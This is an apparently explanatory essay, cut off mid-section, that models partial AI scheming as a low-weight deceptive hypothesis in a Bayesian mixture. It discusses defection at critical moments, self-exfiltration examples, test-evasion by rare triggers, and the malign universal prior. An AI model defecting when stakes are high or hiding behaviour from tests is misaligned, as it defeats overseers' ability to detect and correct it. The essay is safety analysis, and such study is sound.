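# Bayesian Mixtures with Deceptive Components as a Model of Partial Scheming

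## Mixtures of hypotheses and what a deceptive one would do

A Bayesian learner keeps many candidate explanations of its data at once, gives each a share of belief, and predicts by combining them. AI safety researchers use such learners, with mathematics from the theory of sequence prediction, to study a worry from the literature on "scheming", which is roughly an AI system's hiding of misaligned aims from the people who oversee it. The worry is that a system might behave well almost always, while some part of what it has learned serves a different end and affects the output only when a wrong output would matter a great deal. The model represents that part as one hypothesis among many, with a small share of belief. Nobody trains a large neural network by running Bayes' rule over an explicit list of hypotheses, so how well the model fits real systems is an empirical question, but the model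 is exact enough to reason about.

### How the weights move

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation or action given everything that has happened so far. An example is a weather model that gives a chance of rain for every day based on the record of all earlier days, as opposed to a single prediction such as "It will rain on Tuesday."

The learner starts by giving each hypothesis a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. When an observation arrives, the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior weights. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the observation under its hypothesis (the likelihood), then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1 again.

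A learner has two hypotheses about a coin. "Fair" gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and "biased" gives heads 0.8. The learner starts with weights of 0.75 on "fair" and 0.25 on "biased", and the coin then lands heads three times. After the first toss, the learner computes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and divides both by their sum, 0.575.

| | Weight of "fair" | Weight of "biased" | Mixture's probability of heads on the next toss |
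|---|---|---|---|
| Before any toss | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.575 |
| After one head | 0.652 | 0.348 | 0.604 |
| After two heads | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.638 |
| After three heads | 0.423 | 0.577 | 0.673 |

The last column is the prediction of the posterior mixture, a predictor (or policy) that averages its hypotheses' outputs by posterior weight. The learner never selects a single hypothesis, and after three heads it still gives "fair" a weight of about 42%.

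The ratio of two weights is often easier to follow than the weights themselves. Each head multiplies the ratio of "biased" to "fair" by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. This multiplier, called the Bayes factor, is the probability of the data under "biased" divided by its probability under "fair". Three heads give a Bayes factor of about 4.1, which raises the ratio from 1/3 to about 1.37. Other hypotheses in the mixture don't affect this ratio.

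Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, write the same rule for any countable set of hypotheses. If $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(x_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to everything observed before time $t$, then the posterior weight is

$$w(\nu \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(x_{<t})}$$

The list of hypotheses can be enormous. One of the paper's examples is the set of all programs that compute a policy, with a prior weight proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

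### Scheming, whole and partial

Writers define scheming differently. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the term for systems that seek good scores in training to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses a broader definition, covert misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers and the system conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight.

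Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* distinguishes systems that game their training from systems that at some point take substantial action to gain long-term power over their developers. The two groups only partly overlap. For AI systems well beyond those of its time, the post tentatively guesses that about 60% of the first kind would never take such action, and that about half of the second kind would not have gamed their training. The second, behavioural definition is the useful one for a mixture model, because a hypothesis consists only of the probabilities it assigns to outputs.

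The standard account of how good behaviour can hide a bad aim comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). A robot on a grid runs five episodes. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, but it aims to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The trainers can modify it only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B at once, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that understands this will go to A until the trainers can no longer modify it. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and the switch "defection".

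In a mixture, a deceptive hypothesis matches the honest hypothesis on all ordinary data and departs from it on purpose at a chosen moment, the defection. Since a hypothesis is only a rule, "on purpose" can mean that the rule in effect simulates an agent with aims, whose reasoning picks the moment, or just that the moment is written into the rule as a line of code. Bayes' rule treats both cases alike. The safety concern is that the departure comes when it does the most damage, at a critical moment, which is a rare situation in which one wrong output does great or irreversible harm. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI system that seldom recognises an opportunity to attack but, on one unpredictable occasion, launches a copy of itself inside the developer's own infrastructure, outside the developer's control. Slow sabotage of safety work, by contrast, takes many separate bad acts.

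Partial scheming is scheming that is present in only some of a system's dispositions or contexts, and the mixture makes this idea precise. Suppose that after a long run of data, an honest hypothesis has 99% of the weight and a deceptive one has 1%. This system has no single goal. On ordinary inputs, both hypotheses give the same output, so the weights make no visible difference. At the critical moment, the honest hypothesis assigns the harmful action a probability of 0 and the deceptive one assigns it 1, so the mixture assigns it 0.01. By contrast, an agent with a slightly bad goal would presumably do slightly bad things fairly often, and a full schemer would take the harmful action every time.

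Carlsmith also discusses "mixed models", but means a single agent with blended motives, like an employee who wants good performance reviews partly for their own sake and partly for the money. Carlsmith's test is whether such a system is "*enough* of a schemer to be scary", judged by whether it hides its aims on tests designed to reveal them, whether it would support a takeover long after the current task, and whether it deliberately underperforms or undermines oversight early on. A blended agent's motives jointly influence every decision, whereas a posterior mixture's components are each a complete rule and are combined only by averaging. Whether a posterior mixture is "enough" of a schemer therefore depends on the deceptive component's weight and how much harm its preferred output would do.

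A third way to be partly a schemer is to scheme only in some contexts. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris describe an AI system's decisions as driven by a combination of "cognitive patterns" that gain and lose influence through training, a process they compare to Bayesian updating. They point out that Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus schemed for the sake of animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed overall, though they allow that it may have cared about both values throughout. They think many people conclude too quickly that a scheming system must have the same long-term goal in every context.

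In the Bayesian picture, context-dependence could mean that the context acts as data and shifts weight between hypotheses, or that a single hypothesis with all the weight contains a clause for certain contexts. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the two, even in principle, because a weighted average of rules is itself a rule. For example, the 99-to-1 mixture can be written as one hypothesis that misbehaves with probability 0.01 at critical moments. Calling a system a mixture is therefore a claim about its structure, namely that it has parts whose weights can change separately in response to evidence.

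### Why ordinary data leaves the ratio alone

Let $H$ be the honest hypothesis and $D$ a deceptive one. From the formula above, the ratio of their weights at time $t$ is

$$\frac{w(D \mid x_{<t})}{w(H \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{w(D)}{w(H)} \times \frac{D(x_{<t})}{H(x_{<t})}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor. Before the defection, $D$ gives every observation exactly the same probability as $H$ does, so the Bayes factor is 1. If the prior ratio was 1 to 99, the posterior ratio is still 1 to 99 after ten such observations or ten trillion.

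The deceptive hypothesis can even gain weight in absolute terms. Suppose the prior gives 0.099 to $H$, 0.001 to $D$ and the remaining 0.9 to hypotheses that predict worse than either. As the data eliminates those hypotheses, $H$ rises to 0.99 and $D$ to 0.01. $D$ now has ten times its initial weight because it predicted the data well.

All of this depends on an exact match, because small mismatches compound quickly. Consider a rule that defects at random, with a probability of one in a thousand at each step. Every honest observation multiplies its ratio to $H$ by 0.999, which leaves about 37% of the original ratio after 1,000 observations and about one part in 22,000 after 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if the robot on the grid could not tell which episode it was in, its best plan would be to defect at random with a probability of about 0.61 each time. A hypothesis that predicted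 such a robot would have its ratio to the honest hypothesis cut by 61% with every honest episode. Honest data therefore reduces the weight of hypotheses that defect at random, but not of those that tie defection to something absent from the data so far.

Many innocent hypotheses are protected in the same way. Hubinger and colleagues describe a training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight behave identically there, so their behaviour also gives a Bayes factor of 1. If the wire to the lamp is cut, the two agents behave differently, but the timing of the cut doesn't depend on either objective. A deceptive hypothesis is worse because its error falls where it does the most harm. Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that one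 can trust a prior to predict well and still have no reason to trust it for making decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if they are selected adversarially rather than at random. A guarantee of one error in a million predictions is reassuring only if the error is unlikely to fall on the prediction that matters most.

The defection itself does provide evidence. If $D$ gave zero probability to what happens next, its weight drops to zero at the next update, but by then the mixture has already produced its output.

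### Predictors and policies

The mixtures discussed so far are mixtures over predictors, where the world supplies each new observation. The mixture makes a forecast, the outcome is observed, and every hypothesis is scored, whether or not anyone acted on the forecast. In a mixture over policies, the hypotheses assign probabilities to actions, and the system's own output becomes the next event.

An imitator can get less evidence about its hypotheses than a predictor does. Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Their formula for the posterior includes only the actions that the demonstrator chose. It must leave out the imitator's own actions because they carry no information about what the demonstrator would have done. So an imitator that acts alone for a thousand steps learns nothing about its hypotheses from those steps, whereas a predictor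 would have had a thousand chances to find a bad one.

A learner that ignores this rule and treats its own outputs as data can become confident in a hypothesis even though nothing in the outside world has changed. Suppose the honest component has 99% of the weight and the deceptive one has 1%, and the system happens to produce an output to which the honest component gave a probability of 0.001 and the deceptive one gave 1. The Bayes factor is 1,000 in favor of the deceptive component, which raises its weight to about 91%.

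The other change is that mistakes alter the future. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed environments that restart, which Cohen and colleagues compare to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash. They study an agent whose environment doesn't restart. In that setting an average error rate is a poor measure of safety, since one bad action can lead to situations the demonstrator would never have been in.

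### The assumption that the truth is on the list

Most theorems about Bayesian mixtures rest on realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero. When the honest hypothesis is the true one, the chance that the data ever raises a rival's weight relative to it by a factor of $c$ or more is at most $1/c$. A deceptive hypothesis that starts at odds of 1 to 99 against the honest one therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ever matching the honest one's weight.

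That protection depends on realizability. If every honest hypothesis on the list is only an approximation, a deceptive hypothesis that models ordinary cases better will gain on all of them. If it gives each observation a probability of 0.90 and the best honest hypothesis gives 0.89, the Bayes factor in its favor will be about 70,000 after 1,000 observations. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many realistic contexts, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. The constant ratio is therefore not the worst case, since it assumes that the learner's list includes the truth.

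Paul Christiano introduced the idea of treating deception as a component of a mixture in a 2016 blog post. He argued that the universal prior, which weights every computable hypothesis by how short its program is, may be "malign". The argument is still disputed. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether it makes sense at all, while *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, partly accepts it. Much of the vocabulary comes from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which is about trained networks that pursue their own objectives and has no explicit mixture.

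The two lines of work met in February 2021, when Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented the imitation learner, which asks the demonstrator for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. Christiano replied with a set of bad hypotheses that predict correctly until a decision where an error would be catastrophic. He argued that the approach's success depends on the ratio of the prior weight on treacherous hypotheses to the prior weight on the correct one. Cohen thought that early data would quickly remove most incorrect hypotheses, and called Christiano's hard case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. But early data removes only hypotheses that err early, so it doesn't change the ratio for treacherous hypotheses that err later. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more.

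## When a low-weight component can change what a predictor does

A deceptive component can have 1% of the weight in a posterior mixture, or one part in a million, without changing any ordinary output. Its effect at the critical moment depends on its weight, $w$, and on how the system turns the mixture's probabilities into one output.

### Sampling versus taking the most probable output

If the deceptive component has weight $w$ and assigns probability 1 to the harmful output, while the honest hypotheses assign it probability 0, a system that samples from the mixture will produce that output with probability $w$. A system that always takes the most probable output will never produce it, provided that $w$ is below one half and the honest hypotheses all assign probability 1 to the same alternative.

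When the honest hypotheses disagree, a component with little weight can change which action the predictor favors. Suppose the honest hypotheses hold 99% of the weight and put 50.2% of their probability on action A and 49.8% on action B. A leads by 0.497 to 0.493. If the deceptive component puts its 1% on B, B wins by 0.503 to 0.497. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy turned this into a rule for two-way choices: malign hypotheses with a total weight of at most $\epsilon$ can't have changed the answer if the leading option is ahead by more than $\epsilon$. A near-tie is harmless when both options are good replies, but not when the honest hypotheses are unsure which of two actions is dangerous.

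A low-weight component can also determine which long output is most probable. An honest hypothesis might spread its probability evenly over 200 wordings of a refusal, which gives each wording about 0.005 in the mixture. If a deceptive component puts its whole 1% on one sentence, that sentence becomes the most probable one, even though 99% of the probability is on refusing. Choosing the most probable word at each step (greedy decoding) would usually avoid this, because most refusals start in similar ways.

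Real language models can look much safer under greedy decoding than under repeated sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A single rule that refuses 99.9% of the time would produce the same pattern, so these results don't require a deceptive component.

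### One draw, followed throughout

A language model usually writes by sampling a token (a word or part of one), adding it to the text, and sampling the next token given everything so far. If the model were an exact posterior mixture, its own tokens would count as data and shift the weights of its components. This procedure is equivalent to drawing one component at the start, with probability equal to its weight, and sampling every token from it. A deceptive component with a weight of 1% would therefore produce about 1% of the texts in full, rather than about 1% of the tokens in each text.

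The proof is short. Let $w(\nu)$ be the weight of hypothesis $\nu$ when the output begins, and let $\xi$ be the mixture, so that $\xi(x_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:t})$. The mixture's probability for the next token averages the hypotheses by their current weights. Writing those weights out with Bayes' rule gives

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{<t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}\,\nu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})}$$

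The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is the product of these fractions. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})$$

The right-hand side is also the probability of getting the same text by drawing $\nu$ with probability $w(\nu)$ and then generating every token from $\nu$. The two procedures give every text the same probability, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them.

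Statisticians know closely related results. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, state the one-step version and identify it with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) uses a theorem by Joseph Doob to show that if a Bayesian keeps sampling imaginary future data from their own predictions, the parameter that the data eventually reveal is a draw from the posterior. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces this argument to 1949.

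The system doesn't have to choose a component at the start. While the honest and deceptive components give the same tokens the same probabilities, the weights stay at 99 to 1, and the first token on which they disagree determines which component the system follows from then on. Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 steps in a row, each with probability 1 under the deceptive component and 0 under the honest one. If the system mixed the two at fixed weights at every step, the chance of completing the plan would be $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$. With updating, the first step has a 1% chance, but once it happens, the deceptive component has all the weight and the other 19 steps follow. The whole plan therefore has a 1% chance, the same as a single harmful act.

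### Why a harmful act may go uncorrected

When a mixture over predictions samples a false forecast from the deceptive component, the true outcome arrives one step later and removes that component. A mixture over actions is not corrected this way after a harmful act, because nobody observes what the honest demonstrator would have done. If the mixture wrongly treats its own act as evidence of what the demonstrator would do, the deceptive component's weight rises from 1% to 100%.

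Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, picks a box at random. If it then conditions on its own choice, it assigns probability one to the prize being in that box, because the opened box always held the prize in its training data. The correct probability is still one half. The remedy is to treat the system's own actions as interventions, which do not change the weights, and to update only on what happens afterwards.

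For a deceptive component, this remedy reduces one risk but increases another. The table assumes that the component has a weight of 1%, that the honest hypotheses never produce a harmful step, and that the observations favour neither the component nor the honest hypotheses.

| | Own actions count as evidence | Own actions leave the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive weight after a harmful act | 100% | 1% |
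| Deceptive weight after an honest act at a critical moment | 0% | 1% |
| Chance of completing a 20-step harmful plan | 1% | $10^{-40}$ |
| Chance of at least one harmful act in 100 critical moments | 1% | 63% |

The intervention rule makes long plans nearly impossible, but it doesn't remove the deceptive component, which can try again at the next opportunity. Only the demonstrator's own choice at a critical moment would remove the component, and a sufficiently bad act could prevent the demonstrator from ever making such a choice.

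### The log-loss bound

The standard guarantee for posterior mixtures concerns log loss. The log loss of a forecast is $-\ln$ of the probability it gave to what actually happened, in units called nats, and the excess log loss is the mixture's loss minus the loss of the true hypothesis. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, presents a general form of a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff: over any number of predictions, the mixture's total expected excess log loss is at most

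$$\ln \frac{1}{w_{\text{true}}}$$

where $w_{\text{true}}$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis.

This holds because the true hypothesis $\mu$ is one of the mixture's terms, so the mixture gives any sequence at least $w_{\text{true}}$ times the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the total excess log loss, $\ln \mu(x_{1:n}) - \ln \xi(x_{1:n})$, is at most $\ln(1/w_{\text{true}})$.

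If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of only $2^{-100}$, the guarantee limits the total to about 69 nats, however many predictions the mixture makes. The same limit applies to the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so on average the mixture's probability for a given outcome will be off by more than 0.1 at most about 6,900 times. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves a looser version that holds with high probability instead of on average. Hutter also extends the bound to cases where the list contains a close approximation to the truth but not the truth itself, by adding the total divergence between the two to the limit. If the approximation is off by a fixed amount in every prediction, that added term grows forever.

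None of these theorems limits when the errors occur. Suppose a mixture puts 99% of its weight on the true hypothesis and 1% on a component that defects once. When that component defects, the mixture gives the right output a probability of 0.99, so its excess loss is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. Averaged over a million predictions, that is $10^{-8}$ nats per prediction, too small to notice on a training curve. But the loss is the same whether the wrong output is a misspelled word or a command that shuts down a power grid. If the defection does as much damage as ten million ordinary errors, a 1% chance of it is as bad in expectation as 100,000 ordinary errors.

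The bound permits much worse predictions when the truth starts with little weight. If that weight is $10^{-30}$, the bound allows a total excess loss of about 69 nats. A prediction that puts 99% on a harmful output and 1% on the right one has an excess loss of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, so the bound allows fifteen of them. One such mixture gives a deceptive group 99% of the weight, a second group 99% of the remainder, and so on for fifteen groups, which leaves $10^{-30}$ for the truth. If the groups defect one at a time in that order, the mixture is 99% confident in the harmful output at each defection and still satisfies the theorem.

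The bound is also limited because it averages over the outputs of the true process, which never produces the harmful output. In the 1% example, the average log ratio is about 0.01 nats under the true process but infinite under the mixture, because the mixture sometimes produces an output that is impossible under the true process. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) stress in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a Bayesian imitator can be relied on to be close to its demonstrator only when the average is taken over the demonstrator's behavior. Their concern applies even without deception, because an imitator in an unfamiliar situation lacks the information to rule out actions that its demonstrator would never take, so it has to give them some probability.

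Average-case guarantees do suit some settings. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. He aims for a total loss, relative to an aligned system, of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from one decision, $k$ is the number of decisions made before retraining can take their results into account, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. With $\rho = 1$, $k = 100$ and a million decisions, this is about 100,000 units (ignoring constants), a tenth of the million at stake. If one decision can lose the whole million, the bound rises to $10^{11}$, which is far more than the amount at stake and so guarantees nothing. *online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* identifies the same obstacle in standard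 online-learning results, whose guarantees often weaken in proportion to the gap between the best and worst achievable outcomes.

### Repetition, evidence and selection

A component with a small weight can still change what a predictor does when the stakes are high or the options are nearly tied. Its preferred output is more likely to appear if the predictor is sampled repeatedly, if the evidence favors the component, or if outputs are selected in a way that favors it.

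Repetition makes harm more likely because a language model normally starts each conversation with the same parameters, so each conversation is a new draw. If $N$ conversations reach a critical moment, the chance of at least one harmful output is $1-(1-w)^N$, where $w$ is the deceptive component's weight. That chance is 63% for a 1% component after 100 such conversations, or for a one-in-a-million component after a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times. The weights of deceptive hypotheses also add up if several of them defect at the same moment.

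Evidence can raise the deceptive component's weight. If that weight starts at 1% and the component assigns some input 100 times the probability that the honest component does, its weight rises to just over 50%. Even a system that takes the most probable output will then follow the deceptive component. For a language model, the evidence could come from a prompt.

Selecting among several outputs can give a low-weight component more influence without changing the weights. Suppose a system draws 100 candidate answers independently and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the deceptive component's answer scores higher than the honest ones, the system will output it whenever it appears among the candidates. The chance of that is again 63%. Training that rewards high-scoring outputs could have a similar but lasting effect.

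### What clean tests can establish

A tester who runs a system $n$ times without seeing a harmful output can put an upper limit on the rate of harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* provides for small medical trials with no adverse events. Unless $n$ is small, the limit is close to $3/n$, so after 3,000 clean runs the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Drug regulators use the same rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that not seeing a side effect in trials doesn't show that the drug never causes it.

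A report of "no harmful outputs" often supports only a weak upper limit on the rate of harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a clean run on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, can support only an upper limit of one in 174 for a category of harm whose real rate is one in 10,000. It also calculates that a twofold shift of belief towards safety takes 138 clean samples if the harm rate is one in 100, and 138,629 if it is one in 100,000.

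The $3/n$ rule also assumes independent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several AI developers. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly, Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google, in its Gemini report, counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can serve directly as $n$.

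The limit covers only the distribution of inputs that the tester sampled, which is its most serious restriction for a deceptive component. Even innocent changes to the input can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to 0.0015.

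A deceptive hypothesis can have a much sharper boundary than that. If critical moments make up one in ten million inputs, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99.9% chance of containing none. If it contains none, a clean result leaves the ratio of deceptive to honest weight unchanged. Knowing what to stage is hard, but if testers could stage a critical moment that the deceptive component treated as real, about 300 independent runs would expose a component with 1% weight with 95% confidence.

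### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can learn more from a test with no failures by looking at probabilities instead of counting failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both got safe answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. The method uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

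Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly linearly as the score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. They can then use the top 1% and top 0.1% of a 1,000-query test to forecast the top 0.001%, which is roughly the level that the highest-scoring query would reach in a deployment of 100,000 queries.

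For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries were compared with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on two Claude models and their base versions. Other forecasts covered how many queries would exceed a set probability, and the chance of at least one bad output when each query gets one answer. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the top ones. The errors below are average differences in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

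| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous topics | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large, a factor of about 50. Yet 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of large misses must account for much of the average. When 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones, and the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

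Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17. The last row of the table comes from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere, asked under many different system prompts. A model's choices on such questions may not match what it does as an agent.

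Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries, drawing test and deployment queries from the same source. Their method also requires rare failures to be the far end of a continuous range, so that mildly risky queries carry information about very risky ones. A deceptive component might show up in such a range if it gives harmful outputs small probabilities on inputs that resemble its critical moment. If it defects only on queries with a feature that no test query has, it adds nothing to any of the measured probabilities, and the fitted line would be the same without it.

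Other researchers estimate small probabilities directly, a task that *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes from forecasting. The usual method is importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Yang and colleagues altered its parameters instead, and measured events as rare as one in a billion in two small models. In their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation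 in Language Models*, use no altered copy and give more of the sampling budget to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the event.

These methods could in principle measure a very small $w$ at a known critical moment, but someone still has to supply that input or a distribution that includes it. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* likewise sets the goal of estimating the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on a particular distribution of inputs. A deceptive hypothesis can make that probability zero on any distribution that leaves out its critical moment.

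## The argument that simple priors contain deceptive hypotheses

Tests that leave out the critical moment can't measure a deceptive hypothesis's weight, so some researchers have tried to work out how much weight such hypotheses would have before any data arrives. Most of this work concerns the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s and which favors short programs. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that when someone uses this prior to make an important decision, deceptive hypotheses may hold most of the weight.

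Nobody can compute the prior exactly, but it serves as an idealised model of a learner that prefers simple explanations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that researchers now regularly use the prior to try to understand deep learning. The debate about Christiano's argument has taken place mostly in forum posts, ten of which appear in the reading list *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026).

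### Weighting programs by length

The definition starts with a universal machine, $U$, a computer that can run any program and whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. The prior probability of a string $z$ is the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with $z$:

$$M(z) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=z*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. To predict the next bit, the learner divides the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string seen so far, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out. After 0101, the probability of a 1 is $M(01011)/M(0101)$.

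*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out that this sum agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture in which each hypothesis $\nu$ has prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length of the shortest program for it. A hypothesis that is $k$ bits shorter than a rival therefore starts with $2^k$ times the rival's weight. A 10-bit difference gives a factor of about 1,000, and a 30-bit difference gives a factor of about a billion. Data that both hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change this ratio.

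*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if a computable process generates the data, the mixture's predictions under this prior become accurate given enough observations. But this can take many observations. For an honest program of 1,000 bits, the log-loss bound allows 150 predictions in which the mixture puts 99% probability on a false output.

Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) restates the standard result that changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, and hence the number of prediction errors, only by a constant. The constant can be large, and Sterkenburg argues that no prior is truly universal. Christiano's argument uses this freedom to choose the machine.

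### From a short program to a false prediction

Christiano imagines an AI system that predicts the bits coming from a camera to make economically significant decisions. The honest program simulates the laws of physics, finds the camera in the simulated universe and reads off its bits. The argument is that a deceptive program could rival it.

1. Very short programs can simulate whole universes, because the prior penalises length and ignores running time. Christiano guesses that an abstract computer with only two to four internal states could be enough.
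2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve in it and come to control most of it.
3. The program also needs a rule for reading its output from the universe, such as recording one location at regular intervals. Agents who have worked out their own physics can guess which reading rules are simple and take control of the places those rules would read.
4. Some agents would want influence in other universes. They can simulate those universes, look for people who use the prior to make important decisions, and choose one of the data streams that those people are trying to predict. They then write that stream in the places they control.
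5. In the programs where the agents guessed correctly, the output matches the data. The agents keep it accurate until a decision they care about, and then write a false continuation that will lead to the decision they want.

Most of the agents' attempts fail, but Bayes' rule removes the failures and keeps the programs whose output happened to match.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses an imaginary programming language to show why the shortest route can be indirect. A letter of code in this language counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row, but text inside quotation marks is exempt. Ordinary Python has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as code. The shortest version of almost any program therefore writes `exec` once, with each letter typed ten times, and puts everything else in quotation marks, which bypasses any safety features that the new language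 added. A simulated universe could play the same role as `exec`.

In Christiano's scenario, the deceptive program needs no extra code to switch from correct to false predictions. It contains only a universe and a reading rule, and the plan to deceive comes from the agents' own reasoning. A switch written into the code would take bits to describe, making the program longer than one that stays correct. Xu similarly answers the objection that agents evolve late, after the simplest reading rules have already produced a lot of output. A rule can start reading at some enormous time, and many enormous numbers have short descriptions. The honest program also has to specify when the camera's data begins.

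### Counting the bits

The comparison comes down to two lengths:

$$L_H = \text{physics} + \text{address of the camera}$$

$$L_D = \text{agents' physics} + \text{reading rule} + \log_2\frac{1}{q} + \log_2\frac{1}{r}$$

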